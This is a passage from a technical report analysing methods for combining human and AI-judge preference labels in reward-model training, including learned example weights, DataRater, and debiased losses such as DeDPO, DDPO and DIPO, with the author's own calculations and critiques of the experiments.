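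### Human and Gemini labels together

For the mixture experiment, Driss and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 45,000 human-labelled comparisons, on 110,000 Gemini-labelled ones, and on both together. They trained each version with equal weights and with learned weights. The target set had 3,000 comparisons and the test set had 547, all from Arena's Expert collection. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes this collection as containing only the hardest prompts from expert users. It makes up about 5.5% of Arena's preference data.

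With equal weights, the mixture did worse than the human labels alone. With learned weights, Gemini labels alone came much closer to the human result, and the mixture had the lowest loss. The text ranks the results but doesn't give the losses, so it's unclear how large the improvement was.

The most informative comparison is between the weighted mixture and the weighted human labels. Both searches used the same 3,000 target comparisons, so access to those labels can't explain why adding Gemini's labels helped. That access could explain part of the weighted mixture's lead over pooling, because the pooled model apparently never trained on the target comparisons. By Arena's 5.5% figure, the 45,000 human comparisons include about 2,500 expert ones, so adding the 3,000 target comparisons to ordinary training would have more than doubled the number of expert comparisons (own arithmetic).

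The human-only model also trained for fewer steps, about 350 in one pass through its data compared with about 1,210 for the mixture (own arithmetic). The unweighted mixture didn't beat the human-only model despite the extra steps, but they may have helped the weighted mixture. Driss and colleagues also plot runs on datasets of equal size, which avoid this problem, but they base their main claim on the runs with unequal datasets.

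With only 547 test comparisons, the standard error for accuracy is about 2 points. For the loss, it is about 0.02 if the model is calibrated and always gives its predicted winner a 75% probability. If two models pick different winners in 9% of the test comparisons, their accuracies would have to differ by about 3.6 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (own arithmetic).

The most important missing baseline is a single tuned weight for each source. In the earlier random-flip example, which used a mixture of this size, pooling barely improved on human labels alone, while a human-to-AI ratio of 2.8 gave a clear gain. One well-chosen ratio could therefore produce much the same pattern. This could be tested by replacing every learned weight with its source's average and retraining. If the loss stayed the same, the individual weights would have added nothing beyond those averages.

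One result does suggest that individual weights matter. A source weight has no effect when all the labels come from Gemini, yet learned weights brought the Gemini-only model much closer to the human one, so they must have differed usefully among Gemini's labels. The more accurate labels may have received higher weights, but so may prompts that resemble those in Expert. Learned weights also lowered the Expert loss for human-only datasets of every size, which had no AI labels to discount. Repeating the experiment with a target set drawn from ordinary Arena prompts would remove most of the benefit of matching the topic and make the effect of label quality easier to see.

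The search can also overfit the target set. With 155,000 weights and 3,000 target comparisons, there are about 52 weights for every trusted label (own arithmetic). When Driss and colleagues weighted all of their human data for Expert, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones fitted the target set better and the test set worse. They also saw possible overfitting in the mixture experiment, where the target and test losses didn't fully track each other. Engstrom and colleagues had seen the same problem when they tuned 270,679 example counts on a handful of target samples.

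The paper comes from researchers at Arena, several universities and Hiddenweights. Hiddenweights works on automating AI training, so it has a commercial interest in methods like this one. It employs Driss and Yejin Huh, and Andrew Ilyas is its co-founder and chief scientist as well as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper dates from October 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

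### Adapting to science, mathematics and coding

The clearest gain comes from a different test, which used only human training labels. Driss and colleagues trained on Arena votes but chose the weights to suit comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, which they call STEM. The STEM labels came from specialist annotators or checks of mathematical correctness, and the target and test sets had 6,796 comparisons each.

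Learned weights lowered the test loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572. The unweighted model was only slightly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. The geometric mean probability of the correct label rose from 51.5% to 57.3%. The 0.106 drop in loss is many times the standard error, which is roughly 0.006 for a test set of this size (own arithmetic). As with source weights, some of the drop may come from better-sized score gaps rather than better rankings.

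They also compared learned weights with three older methods that estimate how each training comparison affects the target loss and keep only the most helpful ones. The table shows results for the full set of Arena votes. Each run repeated the selected comparisons until the dataset had its original size, so every run took the same number of steps.

| Selection method | Test loss, keeping 10% | Test loss, keeping 90% | Shorter response preferred, keeping 10% |
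|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1.739 | 0.643 | 80.6% |
| Influence functions | 1.764 | 0.627 | 57.2% |
| TRAK | 1.023 | 0.619 | 45.3% |

People preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of comparisons in the full dataset. Aggressive selection changed that share, most of all with TracIn, and produced models that did far worse than guessing. Choosing comparisons one by one can therefore create a length bias that the full dataset didn't have. The check on response lengths covers only the selection methods, so it's unknown whether the learned weights have a similar effect.

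Learned weights gave a lower loss than the best selection result, by 0.041 on this dataset and by 0.025 to 0.033 on three others. The best selection result here was TRAK's 0.619, which implies a loss of 0.578 for learned weights (own arithmetic). Elsewhere the paper reports a noticeably lower loss of 0.5572 for the same data and target, so the search settings evidently matter.

The search also takes a lot of computation for such a small model. With 77,000 human comparisons, it needed four passes and 58.3 GPU-hours before its loss was at least as low as that of every other method given the same computation.

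### Dividing scarce trusted labels

A developer with a few thousand trusted labels could simply train on them. To test that option, Driss and colleagues ran the three-way comparison mentioned under pooling, with 33,000 Arena votes and between about 1,700 and 6,796 STEM comparisons. When they split the STEM comparisons, they held back 250 as the target set and trained on the rest.

Holding back 250 comparisons gave the lowest test loss at every budget. That was 15% of the smallest budget and 4% of the largest (own arithmetic). The weighted model did better even though it trained on fewer STEM comparisons, so for STEM the gain can't come only from extra trusted labels. The same test on the human and Gemini mixture would show whether learned weights beat pooling when both have the same labels.

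### Finding bad votes

Another experiment added the 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity to between 10,000 and 100,000 human votes. With equal weights, the flagged votes could raise the loss on Expert, especially when there were few human votes. Learned weights removed this increase in almost all cases.

The weights of the bot votes drifted down over the search, although the search tuned them only on the target loss. This is better evidence that learned weights respond to label quality than the STEM result is, but it isn't conclusive, because bots may also write unusual prompts. It also doesn't show that the method would find an AI judge's errors, which are likely to be subtler. On the two largest datasets, with 60,000 and 100,000 human votes, the search clearly overfitted the target set.

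### Predicting weights from text

A separate number for each comparison can't be applied to new data. Driss and colleagues therefore also learned a rule that predicts the weight from the text:

w = softplus(a · φ + b), where softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z).

The softplus function keeps the weight positive. The list φ contains 1,536 numbers for the prompt and 1,536 for each of the two responses. They come from an embedding model, a network that represents the meaning of text as numbers. The rule has 4,609 parameters, with 4,608 coefficients in a and one constant b. On 45,000 Arena votes mixed with up to 2,000 STEM comparisons, it did about as well as learning a separate weight for each comparison.

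The rule came from a search on the smaller dataset with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but it also worked on data the search had never used. When it was applied to all 155,000 Arena votes to train models of up to 7 billion parameters, it beat equal weights at every size. Reusing the rule this way spreads the computation for the search over many training runs.

For the same data, the largest model needs roughly 14 times as much computation as the smallest (own arithmetic). *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that the choice of training data generally affects small and large models similarly, even when the large model uses 175 times as much computation. The effects sometimes differed when the small model was much smaller than the large one, so success at 7 billion parameters doesn't guarantee success at several hundred billion.

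Weights can also be tuned for a goal that works poorly as a training loss. Arena records which language model wrote each response, so Driss and colleagues checked whether a reward model's average scores ranked the language models in the same order as people's votes. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.541 with equal weights, 0.565 with weights tuned on the Bradley-Terry loss and 0.625 with weights tuned on a smooth version of the rank correlation. Training the reward model directly on that smooth version gave only 0.325.

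The text rule's inputs don't include a label's source, so it would give similar weights to a human label and a Gemini label on similar text, even if the human label was far more reliable. A developer could add an input that is 1 for human labels and 0 for AI labels, and combine it with the text features so that the difference in weight between sources can vary by topic (own suggestion). Driss and colleagues tested the rule on human votes and STEM comparisons, but not on the mixture.

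In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, Du, Zhao and Li (2026) give uninformative inputs as one of two reasons for the disappointing results of learned weighting rules. They studied synthetic images for training classifiers and used one-step gradients. A rule that took only the raw image as input and was trained on small batches did no better than equal weights.

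The other reason is noise. As some examples gain weight, the rest have to help more to keep theirs, so a few come to dominate. In batches of 64 or 256 images, a single image held between a twentieth and a quarter of the total weight, so the update to the rule depended heavily on it. Larger batches made the updates steadier, and Du and colleagues also gave the rule inputs that described each image's relation to the rest of the data and to the course of training. With both changes, accuracy was on average 5.49% higher than with no selection, but either change alone helped little or not at all.

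### DataRater

A similar method works at larger scale on ordinary text. In *DataRater* (2025), Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 50-million-parameter model to score documents for training language models. They took metagradients through two training steps of eight 400-million-parameter models, then discarded the lowest-scoring documents.

On unfiltered text, filtering with the rater saved up to 46.6% of the computation that a 1-billion-parameter model needed to reach the same performance. That figure accounts for the computation used in filtering but not in training the rater. Training the rater took 58.4% as much computation as training one such model, so the method saves computation overall only if several models use the filtered data. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across three datasets, four model sizes and seven measures.

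Differentiating through four or eight steps worked about as well as two, whereas Driss and colleagues differentiate through a hundred or more. The number of steps needed may depend on the kind of error. Much of the text that the rater rejected was garbled or badly encoded, which may do harm immediately. The effect of a judge's slight preference for long answers may appear only after many steps, as in the two-parameter example.

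In their experiments, Calian and colleagues drew the target data from the same distribution as the training data. That makes sense for learning faster from a text collection, but with mixed preference labels it would put the AI judge's labels, and its biases, into the target set.

### Why a small bias can survive fine-tuning

Driss and colleagues support their method with the theorem from the section on fixed weights, in which a small label error survives fine-tuning. The theorem's assumptions show when choosing comparisons can work better than training on AI labels first and human labels last.

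The model is a linear regression in which only the first feature should affect the prediction. There are also more weak features than training examples. Half of the source labels are correct. The other half are too high by δ when the second feature is positive and too low by δ when it is negative. An unrelated feature determines which half an example falls in.

Fitting all the source data gives the irrelevant feature a coefficient of δ/√(2π), or about 0.4δ. If δ is 0.5, the squared error is 0.040. In the earlier case where at least a quarter of the error remains after fine-tuning, that leaves at least 0.010 (own arithmetic). The error remains because the model can fit the few correct target labels by adjusting its many weak features instead of the irrelevant one.

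The alternative procedure considers every subset that contains a fixed share of the source data, below one half. It fits a model to each subset and keeps the subset whose model has the lowest target loss. Since half the labels are correct, a large dataset almost certainly contains a subset with no wrong labels, and the error of the model fit to that subset falls to zero as the data grow. With only four target examples, the expected error of the selected model is at most 12 times that error, so it also falls to zero. Four examples are enough because the weak features stop affecting the predictions in the limit, which leaves only two coefficients to get right.

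No real algorithm can search this way, because choosing 400 examples from 1,000 would mean comparing about 10^290 subsets (own arithmetic). Driss and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show that metagradients find the best subset. The theorem also assumes that the target labels are correct, and it is about predicting numbers, not preferences.

A companion theorem shows that selection can help even when every source label is correct, by favouring examples that make the model rely on the features that matter in the target set. A lower target loss therefore doesn't prove that the weights identify wrong labels. In the theorem's construction, the advantage of selection disappears when the source and target inputs have the same distribution.

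The assumption that fits an AI judge worst is that correct labels are spread evenly over the feature that causes the bias. If a judge always picks the longer response, its labels are correct only where the longer response is better. A selector that discarded every wrong label would therefore leave a dataset in which the longer response always wins, and a reward model trained on it would still learn to favour length (own derivation). To correct the bias, the training data need human labels on comparisons where the shorter response is better.

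## Correcting AI-label bias with comparisons labelled by both people and AI

If people label some of the comparisons that the AI judge also labels, the developer can measure how much the judge's labels distort the loss. The developer can then subtract that distortion from the loss on a much larger AI-labelled set.

### The debiased loss

Suppose people and an AI judge have both labelled n_l comparisons, and the judge alone has labelled n_u others, usually many more. Write L_AI(large) for the average Bradley-Terry loss on the AI-only comparisons. On the small set with both labels, write L_H(small) for the average loss with the human labels and L_AI(small) for the average loss with the AI labels. The debiased loss is

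L_debiased = L_AI(large) + [L_H(small) − L_AI(small)].

The proof that this works needs one condition, which is that both sets are random samples from the same pool of prompts and responses. For any fixed reward model, with E for the expected value,

E[L_AI(large)] = E[L_AI(small)], because the two sets are alike;

E[L_debiased] = E[L_AI(large)] − E[L_AI(small)] + E[L_H(small)];

so E[L_debiased] = E[L_H(small)].

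The proof doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy. Even if the judge labelled at random, the expected loss would equal the human-label loss, although the loss would be noisier.

For one kind of comparison, a flexible model trained on the debiased loss learns

σ(d) = AI rate (large) + human rate (small) − AI rate (small),

where each rate is the share of labels for response A (own derivation). Suppose the judge picks the short answer in 30% of the large set. On 400 comparisons with both labels, people pick it 58% of the time and the judge 28%. The model learns 0.30 + 0.58 − 0.28 = 0.60. The human labels alone would have given 0.58. The judge's lower rate on the small set suggests that this sample happened to contain slightly fewer good short answers than usual, and the formula allows for that.

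To use this loss on Driss and colleagues' mixture, a developer would need Gemini to label the 45,000 human-labelled comparisons too. This would cost under $450 at Lambert's price for AI labels (own arithmetic).

### A factor that sets how far to use the AI labels

The idea comes from statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of real measurements with a machine-learning model's predictions. Its confidence intervals for means and regression coefficients are valid without any assumptions about the model, and better predictions make them narrower.

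Poor predictions can make them wider than the intervals from the real measurements alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this with a factor λ:

L_λ = L_H(small) + λ[L_AI(large) − L_AI(small)].

At λ = 0 the AI labels have no effect, and at λ = 1 this is the debiased loss above. The bracket has an expected value of zero, so the loss is unbiased for every λ. To estimate an average, the best value is

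λ* = Cov(human label, AI label) / [(1 + n_l/n_u) Var(AI label)],

where Cov is the covariance and Var the variance. The more closely the AI labels track the human ones, the larger λ should be.

Like λ, a source weight sets how much AI labels influence the model, but a poorly chosen source weight can bias what the model learns. Suppose people choose the short answer 60% of the time and the AI judge chooses it 30% of the time. If the AI labels make up half of the weighted loss, the model learns a probability of 45%, however much data there is. With λ set to 0.5, it still learns 60% on average, and a poor choice of λ only adds random error (own arithmetic). The best source weight therefore depends on the judge's bias, while the best λ depends on the correlation between the judge's labels and people's.

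The developer has to estimate that correlation from the comparisons with both labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when the labels follow a normal distribution, tuning λ on the data helps only above a minimum number of human labels. If the correlation is zero, the tuned estimate is always worse than the one from human labels alone. A single λ for thousands of comparisons should be safe, but a narrow topic could have too few human labels for its own λ to help.

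### Target labels of 2.8 and −7.2

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the debiased loss to train image generators with DPO. It averages the AI-label loss over all comparisons, including those that people labelled. This is the same as setting λ = n_u/(n_l + n_u), the share of comparisons without a human label.

They also show that their loss is equivalent to an ordinary loss with altered labels. Write z for the human label, which is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise, and g for the AI label, which can be a probability. A comparison with only an AI label keeps the target g. One with both labels gets the target

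g + ((n_l + n_u)/n_l)(z − g).

With 1,000 human-labelled comparisons and 9,000 without human labels, the multiplier is 10. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.8, the target is 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.8 when the person prefers A, and 0.8 − 10 × 0.8 = −7.2 when the person prefers B.

The targets 2.8 and −7.2 fall outside the range of a probability because each human label has to correct ten comparisons, but they average out correctly. Suppose people prefer A 60% of the time. The average target on the human-labelled comparisons is then 0.6 × 2.8 + 0.4 × (−7.2) = −1.2. The other nine-tenths of the data have a target of 0.8, so the overall average is 0.1 × (−1.2) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.60 (own arithmetic).

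The overshoot makes training noisy. The gradient with respect to the score gap d is σ(d) minus the target, so at d = 0 its size is 2.3 for a target of 2.8 and 7.7 for one of −7.2, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary label. If the judge gives plain verdicts and agrees with people 68% of the time, the average squared gradient near ties is 12.5 times that of ordinary pooling. Drawing half of each batch from comparisons that have both labels, and scaling their loss down to match, lowers this to about 3.9 times (own derivation).

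The loss also has no lower limit. For a target t, the loss is l(d) + (1 − t)d, where l is the Bradley-Terry loss. A target of 2.8 gives about −18 at d = 10, and a target of −7.2 gives about −72 at d = −10 (own arithmetic). The correction for known flip rates has the same problem, but here it affects only the comparisons with human labels.

This is most likely to happen on small topics. Suppose that on one of them the judge picks A 70% of the time in the large set. On the 20 comparisons with both labels, people pick A 19 times and the judge picks it 12 times. The formula gives 0.70 + 0.95 − 0.60 = 1.05, which no finite gap can match (own arithmetic).

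A smaller λ reduces both problems. For any λ below 1, the loss is a source-weighted loss that gives the AI-only comparisons a share of λ and the human-labelled ones a share of 1 − λ, with human targets of

(z − λg)/(1 − λ).

At λ = 0.9 these are again 2.8 and −7.2. At λ = 0.32, they are about 1.1 and −0.4 (own derivation).

The correction also fails if the judge has already learned from the same human labels. The judge would then reproduce those labels, so z − g would be close to zero and the judge's errors on other comparisons would stay uncorrected. Pham and colleagues therefore prefer a pretrained judge to one trained on the human-labelled set. For the same reason, comparisons used as examples in the judge's prompt should stay out of the correction.

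### When the two sets are not alike

The proof fails if the comparisons people label are not representative of the data. Suppose people pick the short answer 60% of the time on all comparisons. The AI judge also picks it 60% of the time on the half it finds easy, but only 30% of the time on the half it finds hard, so its overall rate is 45%. If people label only the hard half, the correction adds 30 points to that overall rate, and the model learns 75% instead of 60% (own arithmetic). Sending people the comparisons where their labels help most, as Miranda and colleagues do, would cause this error.

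Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, solve a similar problem for leaderboards that rank language models by Bradley-Terry scores. These leaderboards often collect more votes on some pairs of models than on others. The method divides each vote's contribution by the probability of choosing that pair, so votes on rarely chosen pairs count more, and it sets a separate λ for each pair. Reward-model developers could weight human labels in the same way if every comparison had a known, nonzero chance of going to a person (own suggestion).

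The responses can also differ. A developer may have old human labels on responses from one model and new AI labels on responses from another. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, handle this with a method called debiased DPO, or DDPO. It uses λ = 1 and multiplies each comparison's correction by a density ratio:

[π_AI(A)/π_H(A)] × [π_AI(B)/π_H(B)].

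Here π_AI(A) is the probability that the model that wrote the responses in the AI-labelled data gives response A to the prompt, and π_H(A) is the same probability for the model that wrote the responses in the human-labelled data. If the first model is twice as likely as the second to write each of the two responses in a comparison, that comparison gets a weight of four. With these weights, the small set can represent the large one, and the proof holds again.

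For long responses these ratios can become extreme, so a few comparisons could dominate the correction. If one model gives every token 1% more probability than the other, two responses of 200 tokens each get a ratio of about 54. If it gives every token 1% less, the ratio is 0.018 (own arithmetic). Xia and colleagues assume bounds on the ratios in their theory, which rules out the worst cases. The ratio also covers only the responses, so it wouldn't correct for a difference in prompts, for example if people labelled everyday questions and the judge labelled coding problems.

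### Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption

The debiased loss still fits one score per response, so it can't represent preferences that form a cycle, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Xia and colleagues' second method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), instead estimates how often people would prefer the chatbot's responses to those of a fixed reference model. Training increases this win rate minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

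At each step, the chatbot writes one response to a prompt and the reference model writes two. The judge compares the chatbot's response with each of the other two, and the average of the two results is a first estimate of the win rate. The method then subtracts the judge's average error on human-labelled comparisons, weighted by density ratios so that comparisons count more if they resemble those between the chatbot and the reference model. For example, if the judge estimates a win rate of 70% and overstates the chatbot's wins by a weighted average of 8 points on the human-labelled data, the corrected estimate is 62%.

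DIPO's bias depends on the error in the judge's probabilities multiplied by the error in the density ratios, so it is small if either the probabilities or the ratios are accurate. Its drawback is the computation needed for the chatbot to write new responses throughout training and for the judge to label them. Xia and colleagues trained DIPO for only one pass over the data, and in the dialogue test they limited responses to 32 tokens.

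### The price of assuming nothing about the judge's errors

The correction provably removes bias, but training on the human labels alone is also unbiased, so the AI labels are useful only if they reduce random error.

Take near-ties, where people and the judge each choose A about half the time. If they agree on a share A of comparisons, their labels have a correlation of ρ = 2A − 1. The variance of the debiased estimate, relative to that of the human labels alone, is

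1 − 2λρ + λ²(1 + n_l/n_u).

The best λ is ρ/(1 + n_l/n_u), which lowers the relative variance to 1 − ρ²/(1 + n_l/n_u). With unlimited AI labels, the relative variance falls to 1 − ρ², so the correction gives at most the precision of 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels (own derivation, using the *PPI++* formula). Here ρ² is the share of the variation in human labels that the AI labels explain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses ρ² to plan how many real measurements a study needs.

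At Arena's agreement rate of 68%, ρ is 0.36 and ρ² is 0.13. The correction is then worth at most about 15% more human labels. The table gives the limit for other agreement rates, with the value of one AI label if the developer knew that the judge's errors were random flips (own arithmetic, assuming error-free human labels in the last column):

| Agreement | Change in effective human labels, best λ | Change, λ = 1 | Value of one AI label if flips are random |
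|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +4% | −38% | 0.04 |
| 68% | +15% | −22% | 0.13 |
| 75% | +33% | 0% | 0.25 |
| 80% | +56% | +25% | 0.36 |
| 90% | +178% | +150% | 0.64 |

If the AI's errors are random flips, the value of its labels keeps growing with their number. At 68% agreement, this makes the 110,000 AI labels in Driss and colleagues' mixture worth about 14,300 human labels. Adding the same AI labels to the 45,000 human labels through the debiased loss is worth only about 4,600 human labels, and adding an unlimited number would be worth about 6,700 (own arithmetic).

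If the AI judge flips labels at random, a majority of AI labels for A is direct evidence that people prefer A. But if the judge could be wrong in any way, that majority might come entirely from bias, so the AI labels are useful only for measuring how the human-labelled sample differs from the rest of the data.

The table also shows that λ = 1 does harm below 75% agreement. The same threshold applies to *DeDPO*'s choice of λ, whatever the sizes of the two sets (own derivation). Xia and colleagues' bound for DDPO leaves out constants, so it can make the correction look more valuable than it is. Its human-label term is proportional to √(ν/n_l), where ν is the rate of disagreement, so a rate of 32% seems to triple the effective number of human labels. Near a tie, however, the difference between the two labels has a variance of ν, while a human label alone has a variance of 0.25. Subtracting the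 AI label at 32% disagreement therefore adds noise there (own derivation).

A better judge gives a larger gain. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated how many of a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries to 30 human-labelled queries lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50. That is equivalent to having about 62% more human labels, and implies a correlation of about 0.62 between the AI and human labels (own arithmetic). Judgments on 3,000 queries worked almost as well as 60,000. The formula predicts this, because 100 AI labels for every human one already give 99% of the possible reduction in variance.

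Assumptions about the judge's errors can increase the gain, but wrong assumptions make the results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction that removes a judge's preference for longer answers, assuming that length is unrelated to quality. On Nectar, where longer answers tend to rank higher, the method found 52% of the true top two answers with the correction, down from 58% without it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes an intermediate approach to testing language models. It estimates the judge's true and false positive rates on a small human-labelled set, then applies them to the large set labelled by the judge.

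### Image generators trained with the debiased loss

Pham and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, on 5,000 pairs of images. People had labelled 1,250 of the pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images and text, labelled the other 3,750. The table gives the PickScore, which comes from a model trained to predict people's choices between images:

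| Dataset and generator | 1,250 human labels | Naive mixture | Debiased mixture | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiFA-5K, SD 1.5 | 21.76 | 21.71 | 21.91 | 21.88 |
| FiFA-5K, SDXL | 22.57 | 22.61 | 22.83 | 22.84 |
| HPDv2, SD 1.5 | 21.61 | 21.69 | 21.66 | 21.61 |
| HPDv2, SDXL | 22.48 | 22.52 | 22.55 | 22.53 |

The debiased mixture scored higher than the human labels alone in all four rows and higher than the naive mixture in three. Its scores were also close to or slightly above those from training on 5,000 human labels. Matching those scores is easy on HPDv2, because quadrupling the human labels raised the score by at most 0.05.

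The theory doesn't predict gains this large on FiFA-5K. Qwen agreed with people on just over 80% of pairs. At that rate, 1,250 human labels would be equivalent to about 1,470 with the λ that *DeDPO* uses and about 1,710 with the best λ (own arithmetic for near-ties), both far below 5,000.

Results with other label sources make the AI labels an even less likely explanation for the gain. CLIP, an older model that matches images to text, agreed with people only about 50% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still scored 21.90 with CLIP's labels, almost the same as with Qwen's, although they should have made the result worse than using human labels alone. When Pham and colleagues flipped 20% of the true labels at random, which gives about the same agreement rate as Qwen, the score was 21.72, slightly below the 21.76 for human labels alone.

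Pham and colleagues argue that the correction suits systematic errors because a model can learn their pattern from the labelled pairs. This could explain why Qwen's labels did better than randomly flipped labels. It can't explain the gain from CLIP, because even a perfect correction of useless labels would only recover what the model already learns from the human labels.

Training differences may explain some of it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, which is about 26 passes over 5,000 pairs but 102 passes over 1,250 (own arithmetic). If the human-only model trained for as many steps, it trained on each pair four times as often and may have overfitted. The debiased loss also has larger gradients, which don't fade once the model fits a label, so it may have changed the generator more in the same number of steps.

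One result does fit the theory closely. With the human labels fixed at about 1,250, the debiased score stayed between 21.89 and 21.96 as the number of AI labels rose from 3,800 to 98,800. The naive mixture's score peaked at 21.82 with 8,800 AI labels and fell to 21.69 with 98,800. The correction prevented the damage from adding too many AI labels, but it gained almost nothing from the extra 95,000.

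An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also compared images from SDXL for 200 prompts, with no human judges. It preferred the debiased model to the naive mixture 76% to 78% of the time on general preference and visual appeal. Against the model trained on 5,000 human labels, the debiased model won about 57% of the comparisons and lost 27% to 31%, although the two models' PickScores were almost equal.

### Language models trained with DDPO and DIPO

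Xia and colleagues tested DDPO on film reviews with the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, and on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate an AI judge, then restored the correct labels on 20% of the comparisons. For the film reviews, labels from GPT-4o mini stood in for human labels.

In a fourth test, two AI judges labelled dialogue responses. The small Qwen3-1.7B served as the AI judge and the larger Qwen3-30B took the place of people, and they agreed 62% of the time. The table gives win rates in per cent, against the starting model for reviews and against the dataset's own responses for the other original tasks. Summaries and dialogue use the lowest-randomness setting:

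| Task | Naive mixture | DDPO | All labels correct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 | 77% |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 90% |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 | 92% |
| Dialogue, two AI judges | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 | 60% |

The last column was calculated for this report. DDPO closed less of the gap in the fourth test, the only one with errors from a real judge.

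The gains over naive mixing are large, but the experiments don't include a model trained on only the correct 20% of labels. By the near-tie formula, that model should outperform both. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, it would train on 2,000 error-free labels, while the naive mixture is equivalent to about 1,300 and DDPO to about 1,100. DDPO's figure is lower because at 60% agreement its correction adds more noise than it removes (own derivation).

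DDPO probably beat the naive mixture because it restored the size of the score gaps. About 32% of the labels in the mixture were wrong. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, the target gap is 0.59 under the naive mixture, too small to change a DPO-trained chatbot much, and the correct 2.20 under the debiased loss (own arithmetic). Training on the correct labels alone or correcting for known flip rates would also give the full gap, so the tests can't show that DDPO gained anything from the AI labels.

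DIPO closed less of the gap. Its baseline is IPO, the same method without the correction. A variant called DIPO+ adds a second estimate of the win rate from the human labels alone. These are again win rates in per cent, with the lowest-randomness setting for summaries and dialogue:

| Task | Naive IPO | DIPO | DIPO+ | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79.9 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
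| Summaries | 66.2 | 71.7 | 77.6 | 85.3 |
| Dialogue | 57.2 | 60.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| Summaries, two AI judges | 77.6 | 79.0 | 82.4 | 84.3 |

Language models supplied the "human" labels in all four DIPO tests. In the last test, Qwen3-30B was the AI judge, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, supplied the labels in place of people. The two models' labels agreed 78% of the time.

DIPO+ was better than DIPO in every row. Adding the human-only estimate has roughly the same effect as lowering λ from 1 to 0.5, and in theory a low λ is better when labels agree only 60% of the time. But DIPO+ uses the sum of two win rates, which is about twice as large as one win rate, so unless Xia and colleagues also doubled the penalty, DIPO+ could move further from the reference model (own derivation). An uncorrected version of IPO that trains on a fixed dataset also did slightly better than DIPO on summaries,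 at 73.1%.

Two runs would show whether the AI labels help in any of these experiments. One would train on the human-labelled comparisons alone, for the same number of steps and with its own tuned learning rate. The other would keep the debiased loss but replace every AI label with a random one. If random labels worked as well as the judge's, the gain would have to come from the way the loss trains the model.
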